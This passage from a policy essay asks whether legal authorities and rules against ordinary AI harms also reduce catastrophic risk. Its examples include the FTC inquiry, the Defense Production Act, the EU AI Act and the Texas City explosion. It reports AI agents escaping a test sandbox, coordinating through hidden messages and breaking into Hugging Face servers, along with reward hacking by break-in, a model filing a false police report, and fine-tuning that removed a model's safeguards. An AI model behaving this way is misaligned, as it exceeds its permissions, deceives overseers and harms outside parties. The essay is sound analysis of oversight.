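The government pointed to the co-benefits, but the majority held that the *Chenery* rule barred its lawyers from relying on them in court, because the EPA had not relied on them when it found regulation appropriate. The justices expressly left open whether the agency could have done so. They sent the case back, but by then many plants had already installed the equipment.

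The EPA has changed its position with nearly every change of president since then:

- In 2016, under President Obama, it considered cost and reaffirmed its finding. Its main argument was that the industry could afford the rule, and it offered the full comparison with co-benefits as an alternative.
- In 2020, under President Trump, it withdrew the finding. It compared the costs with the $4 million to $6 million and gave the co-benefits almost no weight, though it left the limits in force.
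- In 2023, under President Biden, it restored the finding. It argued that the harm from hazardous pollutants was enough by itself, once one included effects that nobody could price, and that the co-benefits made the case stronger.

The agency tightened some of the limits in 2024 and repealed the changes in early 2026, leaving the original limits in place.

### Should co-benefits count?

People who defend counting a rule's unintended benefits argue that preventing a heart attack is just as valuable when the rule that prevented it was aimed at mercury. Agencies also have to consider harmful side effects. If a fuel economy standard leads manufacturers to build lighter cars in which more people die, a court will expect the agency to take those deaths into account. It would be odd to count the deaths a rule unintentionally causes but not the ones it unintentionally prevents. The White House's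 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis accordingly told agencies to look for both beneficial and harmful side effects.

The small figure for mercury was also incomplete. The EPA had valued only IQ loss among children whose families ate freshwater fish they had caught. It estimated that about 240,000 children would gain an average of roughly 0.002 IQ points, and converted this into future earnings. The figure left out fish from shops, possible heart disease in adults, and cancers from other metals in the smoke. An agency that lacks data on the harm it is targeting may need to consider all of a rule's effects to avoid a misleading comparison.

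Opponents reply that Congress wrote separate provisions for separate pollutants. Fine particles have their own part of the Clean Air Act, under which the EPA sets a national standard and the states decide how to meet it. If the agency can regulate particles through a mercury rule, it avoids that procedure and its limits. Opponents add that the EPA may count the same cleaner air as a benefit of several rules, and that a government that wants fewer particles should regulate them directly, which might cost less.

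The opponents have the better argument about whether an agency may act at all, since otherwise a trivial amount of mercury could justify almost any rule that happened to save lives. Their argument is much weaker once the target harm is serious enough to justify acting, because an agency choosing between two ways to remove mercury has good reason to prefer the one that also prevents heart attacks.

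The same dispute could arise over the identity checks for AI companies. Suppose the checks cost $50 million a year and prevent $20 million of fraud. The agency claims they also cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion engineered epidemic by one in 10,000, which is worth $100 million on a simple expected-loss calculation. The benefits are now more than twice the cost, but only because the agency counted a harm outside its remit. Its evidence is also much weaker than the EPA's. The EPA could draw on decades of research comparing death rates in places with cleaner and dirtier air, whereas the one-in-10,000 figure would be a guess, so a judge who accepted co-benefits in principle could still reject this one.

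### The Defense Production Act and reports on powerful models

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 relied entirely on an old statute to create a new duty. Companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order's examples of dangerous capabilities were powerful cyberattacks, the evasion of human control, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

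The authority for this came from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. The Act is best known for letting the president require manufacturers to fill government orders first. It also lets the president demand information needed to administer the Act, and a company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. The Commerce Department had long used this power to survey industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the administration was also looking at legislation in Congress.

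Critics in industry and in the Republican Party objected that the Act was about production. A survey of shipyards helps the government learn whether it can get enough ships. A report on whether a commercial chatbot can explain how to grow a virus concerns a danger to the public, and the Pentagon may not want to buy the chatbot at all. If the power to collect information covered anything relevant to national security, the critics argued, a president could use it to supervise almost any advanced industry.

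A reasonable answer was that Congress has amended the Act many times, and its definition of "national defense" now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The order also required only reports, and no company needed permission to train or release a model. A court would probably find a reporting requirement less "extraordinary" than a plan to change how the country generates electricity.

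In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It explained the duty in terms closer to the statute, saying the government needed to know whether capable models were available to the defence industry, whether they were reliable enough to use, and whether adversaries could steal or sabotage them. This was sensible under *Chenery*, because a court would have examined the reasons the Department gave. But those reasons support a somewhat different duty, because a defence buyer needs to know whether a model works and is secure, while whether it would help a stranger make a weapon matters mainly to everyone else.

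No court decided the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never completed the regulation. Because the duty rested on an executive order, a president could end it without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a statute.

In October 2026 the Trump administration issued its own reporting demand. Its Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told companies to report security incidents involving their models and fix the causes. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the task force considers this a mandatory national security duty, though the article notes that the announcement did not mention monitoring or penalties. Companies have strong reasons to cooperate with the White House, but if one refused, officials would need a statute to compel it and would face the same arguments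 as in 2023.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI laboratories

On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating the AI industry. According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the investigation aimed to uncover dangers to consumers and was the first official US regulatory action on "rogue" AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The official said FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had been worried about the companies even before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but that the attack made the matter more urgent.

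On 14 October the FTC used its general power against unfair or deceptive practices to send Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials matter because the FTC can compare what a company told customers about safety with the company's own records.

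On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic warned investors the same day that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

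Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported on 4 November that the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony. No complaint or settlement appears to have followed by December 2026, so the FTC was probably still gathering evidence then.

An agency needs much less authority to demand information than to impose duties. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have generally enforced such demands if the subject is within the agency's power, the request is reasonably specific and the documents are relevant. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law, and it can question organisations that it probably could not sue. Reuters named METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, among the expected recipients of the FTC's demands. The FTC's power to bring cases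 mostly covers businesses run for profit, but METR may hold relevant evidence about the companies.

If the FTC brought a case, deception would be the easier basis for it, because deception depends on what a company claimed and the subject of the claim hardly matters. A developer that advertises a model as unable to help with biological weapons, knowing that it can, may deceive its customers just as a seller of fake medicine does. The FTC could also hold companies to new promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that six technology companies signed an agreement at the White House in September to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and submit to outside audits. The agreement is voluntary, but Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, expects that the FTC can enforce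 such commitments.

Consumer protection law can therefore apply to a catastrophic risk if a company has made claims about it. But the claims must be likely to affect customers' choices, and someone who subscribes to a chatbot to draft emails may not care how its developer isolates test systems. A company can also avoid liability by promising less, which would leave the FTC with no false claim to act on but would not change the risk.

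The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company broke no promise, but it must show that the practice injured consumers or was likely to. Courts have let it apply this long-standing test to new technology. Between 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times. According to the FTC, they stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers, and the thefts led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham argued that Congress had never given the FTC general authority over cybersecurity. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015 because careless security could injure consumers like any other careless practice.

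The AI incidents fit less well. Hugging Face is a company, so the FTC would probably need to show that the attack harmed its users or was likely to. Infobae reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police. UA.News reports that another Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, and that officials processed none of them. Those events wasted officials' time and might alarm anyone who worries about loss of control, but it is hard to identify a consumer who lost anything.

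Ferguson has argued for a narrow reading of the FTC's authority. He dissented from its action against Rytr, which makes a writing assistant. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he thought the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general tool. But he takes a different position on agents. At an event in September 2026, he said that audit trails showed the agents carrying out instructions, and that developers who give such instructions should be liable for the harm (The Straits Times, *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*).

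The two positions are compatible because the wrongdoer in Rytr's case was a customer, while in the recent incidents the developer was running its own tests. But a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen is much more like Rytr's customers than like OpenAI's test agents, so under Ferguson's reasoning, the FTC's case is weakest against one of the gravest forms of misuse. If a system acted against its instructions, his argument that a tool merely does what someone tells it to would not apply, and the FTC would have to argue that the developer was careless in building or containing the system.

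The FTC is also limited in the remedies it can impose. In 2018 another federal appeals court refused to enforce an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order did not identify any specific act the company had to stop. An order to make AI development "reasonably safe" would have the same defect. Companies sometimes accept broader duties in a settlement than a court would impose, which may be why Anthropic mentioned design changes. But settlements bind only the companies that sign them, and the FTC can set them aside later, as it did in Rytr's case.

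The FTC has acknowledged such limits in the case of companies that use personal data to charge each customer a different price. Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) reports that, in a proposed policy statement, the FTC conceded that Congress had not empowered it to ban this practice outright, but said it would act against unfair or deceptive versions. By the same reasoning, the agency could punish a laboratory that lied about its safeguards, but could not decide which models may be built.

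### Product safety law and fundamental rights in Europe

In the European Union, the legislature itself took a method used against one kind of harm and applied it to another. Since the 1980s, the EU has regulated many goods, from toys to lifts, in the same way. A law sets broad safety requirements, private standards bodies work out the technical details, and the manufacturer checks the product against them before attaching the CE mark and selling it anywhere in the EU. For some dangerous products, an independent body must do this check, which is called *conformity assessment*. For most of these goods, its main purpose was to prevent physical injury.

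The AI Act applies the same procedure to "high-risk" systems, including software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or marks exams. These uses mostly threaten fundamental rights, such as equal treatment and privacy. Once these duties apply, a provider will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. For most uses that threaten rights, the provider will be allowed to assess its own compliance.

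Legal authority was less of an obstacle than in the American cases, because a new statute can adopt any method within the EU's powers, though those powers have limits. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to remove obstacles to trade between member states. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising that relied on the same power, because much of the ban did nothing for trade. In 2006 it upheld a narrower ban and accepted that public health could be a decisive factor in its design. This resembles the compromise on co-benefits, in which the authorised purpose has to justify acting before other purposes may shape the rule.

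Whether the method works for rights is more contested. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced the draft Act to product safety law and argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. These are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights, and companies can afford to send more experts to their meetings than charities can. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights*, also doubt that product safety instruments are suited to protecting rights.

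Testing a product before sale works better for physical safety than for discrimination. An engineer can test a pressure cooker by raising the pressure well above its normal level, and if it holds, it is safe in kitchens across the EU. But suppose recruitment software favours applicants who can lift 40 kilograms, and so rejects more women than men. Under EU law this may be legitimate for a fire brigade and unlawful for an office, because an employer can justify the difference only if the job really requires the lifting. A provider testing the software before sale doesn't know who will use it. A standard could set a minimum impact ratio, but some systems would pass and still discriminate unlawfully, while others would fail despite a good justification.

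Defenders can answer that conformity assessment was never meant to replace the law on rights. A rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination, and the records the provider must keep may give her evidence she would otherwise lack. The Act also requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain systems, which supplies some of the missing context. Checks before sale can also prevent harm that a purely case-by-case approach would miss, because some people would never discover that software had treated them unfairly.

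The defence succeeds if the checks are a minimum and courts continue to decide whether someone's rights were violated, but it fails if judges and officials come to treat the CE mark as proof that a system is lawful.

This method is hard to apply to catastrophic risk for a different reason. Mass casualties are physical injuries, which product safety law was designed to address, but standards bodies base their tests on experience with products that have failed, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. For catastrophic risk, the Act places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk rather than relying on the CE procedure.

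### When old authority is enough

Existing legal authority is easiest to apply to a new technology when the technology causes an injury the statute already covers, as poor computer security did at Wyndham. An AI agent that steals customers' payment details would be an equally easy case, even if the agent itself is novel. A false claim about safeguards against weapons is nearly as easy, because the violation is the deception.

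A power is harder to extend to a new harm when that harm falls on different people or requires a much heavier duty. Suppose the FTC ordered every developer to test new models for knowledge of pathogens and to withhold those that failed. The FTC could not point to a false claim or an injury that a consumer had already suffered, and it would be deciding which products an entire industry could release. Under the major questions doctrine applied in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a court would very likely require clear authorization from Congress and find none. Broad wording in an older statute would be of limited help, because the doctrine applies when an agency relies on such wording to claim a large new power.

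Reporting duties are an intermediate case. They are less burdensome than a ban on release, and a court may be willing to read a statute such as the Defense Production Act as authorizing them. They are a plausible temporary measure while a legislature decides whether to require more. But the agency must seek the information for the statute's own purpose and say so when it imposes the duties, and the next president may revoke any imposed by executive order.

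The legislature has to act to create a lasting duty to test, secure or withhold dangerous models, and a failed attempt can leave regulators worse off. In *West Virginia*, the Court treated Congress's past refusals to pass a similar scheme as a reason to doubt that the EPA already had the power. If Congress rejects a bill on catastrophic AI risk, a company that later challenges an agency's rule can cite that vote.

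## Do measures against ordinary harms also lower catastrophic risk?

Even a regulator with clear legal authority can impose a duty that protects nobody. New York has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, and researchers still cannot tell whether discrimination has fallen. A rule's co-benefits, like its main benefit, depend on firms actually changing what they do. The mercury limits saved lives by reducing other pollutants because power plants installed equipment that worked. If firms can comply with an AI rule without changing anything, the rule will not lower catastrophic risk as a side effect.

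### How a rule can miss its own harm

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which AI rules go wrong. *Regulatory mismatch* occurs when a rule fails to reduce the harm lawmakers used to justify it. *Value conflict* occurs when a rule serves one public aim at the expense of another, often without its supporters noticing.

A mismatch can come from a technical detail. Differential privacy is a method of adding random noise to published statistics, so that readers can infer little about any one person. Its strength depends on a number, ε (epsilon), that the practitioner chooses. In the simplest version, the method guarantees that

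probability of a result with your record in the data ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × probability of the same result without it

If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and the result reveals almost nothing about you. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the guarantee offers almost no protection. A law that requires differential privacy but sets no limit on ε allows either value.

Sometimes a rule changes behaviour in an unhelpful way. Guha and colleagues report that developers commonly satisfy the four-fifths rule by discarding data that correlate closely with race or sex. If those data also best predicted who would do the job well, the software becomes less accurate and may be no fairer.

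Values such as privacy and equality can conflict. An agency cannot check its software for racial bias unless it knows people's race, but the Privacy Act of 1974 requires US federal agencies to limit the personal data they hold. When President Biden ordered agencies to assess racial disparities, 21 of 25 said data problems hindered the work.

Guha and colleagues examine four common proposals for regulating AI and find obstacles to each:

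- Disclosure laws make developers publish information about a system. Developers may be unable to collect some of it, and an agency needs technical expertise to verify the rest.
- Registration laws make them give the government information about certain models. The criteria for choosing those models may not track risk, and developers may find ways to evade them.
- Licensing laws make them meet set conditions before they build or release a model. Regulators would struggle to write one standard for a model with countless uses, and the process could protect large companies from smaller rivals.
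- Auditing laws make someone verify that a system meets a rule or standard. Audits can be effective, but they are expensive, uniform criteria are hard to find, and an auditor may not be independent of the company.

The team's policy brief, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), nevertheless favours adverse event reporting, similar to the system doctors use to report drug side effects, and outside auditing under government oversight. Both would give officials information that only a few companies hold, without requiring a much larger civil service. Limiting the need for new staff matters because, according to Guha and colleagues, fewer than 1% of people who finished a doctorate in AI in 2022 went to work for the government.

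### A bioweapons rule aimed at chatbots

Rules against catastrophe can be mismatched too. In 2023, researchers at MIT asked students with no scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and advised on how to obtain them. The study attracted wide press coverage and contributed to proposals to license large language models, require developers to register them, restrict their free distribution or halt their development.

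Guha and colleagues then looked for the same information on Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. If a chatbot only repeats information that is already public, banning it barely hinders an attacker. The attacker could also use a smaller model that the ban did not cover. In one earlier experiment, a small specialised model generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. Guha and colleagues suggest that if models are multiplying faster than laboratories and suppliers of raw materials, officials might do better to control the laboratories and suppliers.

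They also compare the alarm with one in 2010, when a scientist announced the first synthetic life form and commentators worried that amateurs would soon engineer viruses. The amateurs were mostly learning the basics, but one false alarm is weak evidence about a different technology.

The comparison with Wikipedia is out of date, because it concerns the ChatGPT of 2023 and predates the models that led developers to add safeguards in 2025. It was inconclusive even in 2023, because an encyclopedia that names a pathogen still cannot answer a follow-up question about a failed experiment. The reasoning behind the comparison remains sound, since restricting a model can prevent only the marginal risk, which is the part of the danger that the model adds.

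### Which measures act on a shared cause?

By the same reasoning, a measure against ordinary harms lowers catastrophic risk only if it acts on something that a catastrophe would also require. For misuse, that might be access to a capable model or the model's compliance with harmful requests. For loss of control, it might be a system's tendency to exceed its instructions or a gap in the safeguards around it.

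The table covers seven common measures. "Weights" are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

| Measure and its ordinary purpose | Cause shared with catastrophic misuse? | Cause shared with loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audits, to reveal unequal treatment | No. The auditor compares groups of people and does not examine dangerous knowledge. | No. A system can treat groups equally and still exceed its instructions. |
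| Content filters, to block scams and abuse | Yes, if they also cover weapons and cyberattacks. | Partly. They may block a dangerous act but do not correct the tendency behind it. |
| Customer identity checks, to deter and trace fraudsters | Yes. An attacker also needs access to a model. | No. A system can exceed its instructions with an honest customer or none. |
| Incident reporting, to reveal repeated failures | Indirectly, if reports include failed attempts at misuse. | Indirectly, if reports include minor escapes and disobedience. |
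| Security of model weights, to protect trade secrets | Yes. A thief could run the model without filters or identity checks. | Partly. It can stop a copy from leaving the company but not misbehaviour inside. |
| Testing before release, to find errors | Yes, if testers look for dangerous abilities. | Partly. It may reveal the tendency, but control can fail before release. |
| Labels on AI output, to prevent deception | No. A label does not make instructions for a weapon less useful. | No. A label shows where content came from and restrains nothing. |

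For several measures, the answer depends on how a company carries them out. A law against fraud might lead a company to pay for filtering software and the staff to run it, but someone would still have to extend the filter from scams to biology. Experts also dispute whether developers can reliably label AI-generated text.

A measure can also act on a shared cause and still protect much less well against catastrophe, because a fraudster usually needs many successes and a mass murderer may need only one. Suppose an identity check detects 90% of false identities. A criminal group that submits 100 of them gets about 10 accounts, so the check has removed most of its business. A group planning one biological attack submits 10. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is

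1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

The check cuts the fraudsters' accounts by 90% but lowers the attackers' chance of getting an account by only 35%. The gap narrows if the company notices repeated attempts or watches what customers do after they sign up. A fraud regulator might reasonably accept a 10% failure rate, but an official worried about an epidemic would want those additional precautions.

### Can a narrow fault spread?

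The table separates the tendency to exceed instructions from everyday faults such as bad code or reckless financial advice, but experiments on *emergent misalignment* suggest that the two may be connected. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, after further training well-behaved models on examples in which a user asked for ordinary computer code and received code with hidden security flaws. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions about unrelated subjects. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples had requested similar code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model's apparent deception of the user therefore mattered, since insecure code alone did not produce the effect.

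Later researchers produced the effect with other kinds of bad advice. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured it with a common method. They asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, roughly its conformity with human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

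*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, a large language model, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction they had associated with honesty before the bad training. This reduced the misaligned rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. A correction unrelated to finance therefore removed up to about half of the effect, which is some evidence that the bad financial advice and the wider misbehaviour share a cause inside the model.

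Other results make the effect look fragile. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models trained on reckless advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, with ordinary conversations making up half of the data. Only one model became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18% (±8 points). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven across questions.

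Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect in another model and then tried to reverse it. Just 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to remove the effect, and a second round of bad advice did not bring it back. But much of this apparent success came from a superficial feature of the data, which was that the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the effect did return after the second round.

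They also tested whether the misaligned model had become more willing to answer harmful requests, and found no strong sign that it had. The training had mainly changed how the model answered harmless questions. The experiments are therefore less relevant to misuse, where the danger is that a model will help someone who asks for help making a weapon. They are more relevant to loss of control, although giving a hostile answer is very different from taking a hostile action.

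Even if the effect proved robust, a law against bad financial advice might not produce a co-benefit, because a developer could comply by adding a disclaimer or a filter that blocks bad advice, without changing the model. The wider misbehaviour would become less likely only if the developer removed the bad examples from training or corrected what the model had learned from them. The experiments therefore give regulators a reason to ask how a developer fixed a fault, as well as whether customers still encounter it.

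### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each of which required an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

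According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks found flaws in a shared internal service, used it to reach the internet, and left messages there for agents working on other tasks. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took passwords and other credentials, and obtained some private data.

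The injury was ordinary, because companies suffer unauthorised access and data theft every day and the law already provides remedies. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A regulator ranking incidents by damage would place this one below many thefts by human hackers. It was unusual because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI noticed only on 19 July. The incident was a *near miss*, a small, compensable harm whose circumstances suggested that a far larger one was possible.

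The investigation also found a link between small faults and this large one. AI developers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns credit by completing a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that attempts to find hidden files or probe the system's limits had become more frequent as training went on. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into where the original was stored and copied it. It received a high score, so the training rewarded the break-in.

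A company has commercial reasons to stop this kind of cheating, because customers do not want a coding assistant that fakes its results. If the same tendency later led agents to attack an outside company, correcting it for customers would also have reduced a risk of loss of control. OpenAI says only that the training "may have contributed", and it found its evidence by searching old records after the fact. But this evidence is closer to real conditions than the experiments on bad advice, since OpenAI was not trying to produce misbehaviour and the agents did more than write hostile answers.

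OpenAI believes that measures it already used for its products would have helped. In its technical report, OpenAI states that its production filters would have flagged the agents' output in these tests as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and supporting software that come with its products reduced the agents' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculates that the current version of its software for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

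None of these safeguards was running during the tests. A law that required them only in products on sale would have made no difference. Neither would a duty to test before release, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model and the agents escaped during a test. Identity checks would not have helped because there was no customer to check. But better isolation of the test computers would have hindered both these agents and human intruders.

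OpenAI's account warrants some caution because the company is assessing its own safeguards and has an interest in showing that its products are safe. It commissioned an outside review from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune (2026) reports that it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent agents and misleading messages between them. That combination may be rare, but agents had already reached the internet without permission in late May, during training on unrelated tasks, so the escape did not depend on ExploitGym.

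Those earlier events matter for incident reporting. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the board again, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity took down the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others.

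A reporting duty triggered by an injury to someone outside the company would have applied only from July. A duty to report any unauthorised internet access by an AI system would have applied about six weeks earlier, when there was still time to prevent the attack. Even then, the report would have helped only if someone who received it had recognised its importance, and OpenAI's own staff had the information but did not.

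### Low injury rates at Texas City

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows what can go wrong when managers treat success against ordinary harms as evidence about catastrophic ones. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours while none flowed out. A faulty instrument indicated that the level was falling. The tower overflowed, and the liquid escaped through a vent and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

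The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, which are frequent and usually injure one person. Process safety concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases. The refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries, and the investigators concluded that this had misled BP about process safety. BP's managers measured and rewarded personal safety while the equipment deteriorated and budgets shrank.

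An injury rate can be misleading. For example, a hypothetical refinery has 20 injuries a year from falls and cuts, and a one-in-50 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 15 people. Its managers halve the everyday injuries but neglect maintenance, which doubles the chance of an explosion to one in 25. In most years, recorded injuries fall to 10, but expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.3 to 0.6 a year (15 ÷ 50 and 15 ÷ 25). That increase doesn't appear in the injury record until an explosion happens.

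The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, made a similar mistake. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which, according to the Chemical Safety Board, drew attention away from rarer disasters. OSHA had inspected Texas City several times, mostly after deaths, without identifying the likelihood of a catastrophe. After the explosion, it found 301 serious, wilful violations there.

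Better evidence had been available. In the five years before the explosion, workers had filled the same tower beyond the range of its level instrument in more than three-quarters of start-ups, but they did not report this and managers did not check the computer records. The vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. Some employees did see the danger, and a safety plan from March 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

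The lesson about measurement applies to AI. If complaints about voice-cloning scams halve, that is good news about scams, but it is almost no evidence of whether a model would help with a pathogen or whether agents are escaping from their test systems. An agency that sends inspectors wherever complaints are most numerous may never visit a laboratory whose most dangerous model has no customers. The warnings at OpenAI, like the overfilled tower, were departures from normal operation that had not yet injured anyone outside.

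The separation between causes carries over less well to AI. A handrail prevents falls but does nothing to stop a tower from overflowing, so BP could improve one kind of safety without affecting the other. An AI developer may use the same model to answer customers' questions and to run attacks in a test, and a tendency to cheat can affect both. Some work on ordinary faults may therefore also lower catastrophic risk. The inquiry criticised BP for treating the injury rate as a measure of the risk of a major accident. It did not show that preventing small injuries is useless or harmful.

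Refineries also have an advantage over AI laboratories because engineers have studied many explosions and know which warning signs tend to precede them, such as overdue inspections and liquid above its safe level. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that the board counted developing and tracking safety indicators among the industry's main improvements. AI regulators could start with similar indicators, such as how often agents gain access they should not have, how long staff take to notice, and how often a company runs its most capable models without the usual safeguards. But nobody has yet been able to test such indicators against a record of AI catastrophes, so low numbers would offer only limited reassurance.

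## Does regulating present harms prepare the ground for regulating catastrophic ones?

A rule against an ordinary harm may make a later rule against catastrophe easier to pass and enforce, even if it does nothing to reduce catastrophic risk when it takes effect. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that AI law could develop this way. In their view, lawmakers don't have to choose between regulating present harms and regulating long-term dangers, because concern about each strengthens the case for acting on the other.

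Arbel and colleagues favour *systemic regulation*, which covers AI as a technology from design and training through to release, in addition to rules for particular uses. In one version, a developer would need a licence before building a new system or putting an existing one to a new use, and might have to show that it was safe, accurate and non-discriminatory. An IBM representative urged Congress to regulate only the uses, such as lending decisions. They reply that many risks are inherent in the technology, and that regulators often cannot police every use of a general-purpose model after its release.

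The argument depends on claims about institutions, justification and politics, and each needs its own evidence. For example, an early law could create a capable regulator but be so unpopular that legislators refuse to pass another.

### What an early law provides

Legislators who have already passed an AI law can amend it when a new danger appears instead of starting again. The EU AI Act gives this claim some support. As Kolt recounts in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the first draft, from April 2021, did not mention general-purpose AI. Critics objected, and later drafts covered it. The final Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Legislators added those duties to a bill that already contained definitions and heavy fines, but they did so while still negotiating the bill, which is easier than amending a law they have already passed.

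Colorado's legislature reopened a law and replaced its duty to prevent discrimination with duties mostly to disclose and explain. An early law may also be a poor foundation. If New York extended Local Law 144 to dangerous models, it would rely on modest fines and a department that has struggled to enforce the existing law. The parts most worth building on are general, such as a power to inspect a developer's records and staff who can understand them.

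Arbel and colleagues also expect that officials will have a better chance of noticing dangerous AI systems if governments screen systems for present harms. Tokson, Arbel and Lin give the example of *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024). Red-teaming for abusive language can also show how easily users can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. A developer that has given outside testers access for this purpose has also made some of the arrangements needed to test for knowledge of pathogens.

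But a test designed to find abusive language can miss dangers that appear only after someone alters the model. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which MIT researchers asked one of Meta's language models how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, but an official who checked only the original model's answers would have passed it. The law would have to require tests of what a model can do after it has been altered, and a regulator concerned with abusive language has little reason to ask for them.

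Lawsuits could provide an early warning, since an injured person can often publicize a fault faster by suing than by lobbying for new rules. However, some serious faults injure nobody. Arbel and colleagues mention one at OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to write text that people rated highly. A coding error reversed the goal. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training finished. Arbel and colleagues would treat this as a major accident, but it gave no customer a reason to sue. A regulator would have learned of it only if the company had volunteered the information or had a duty to report it.

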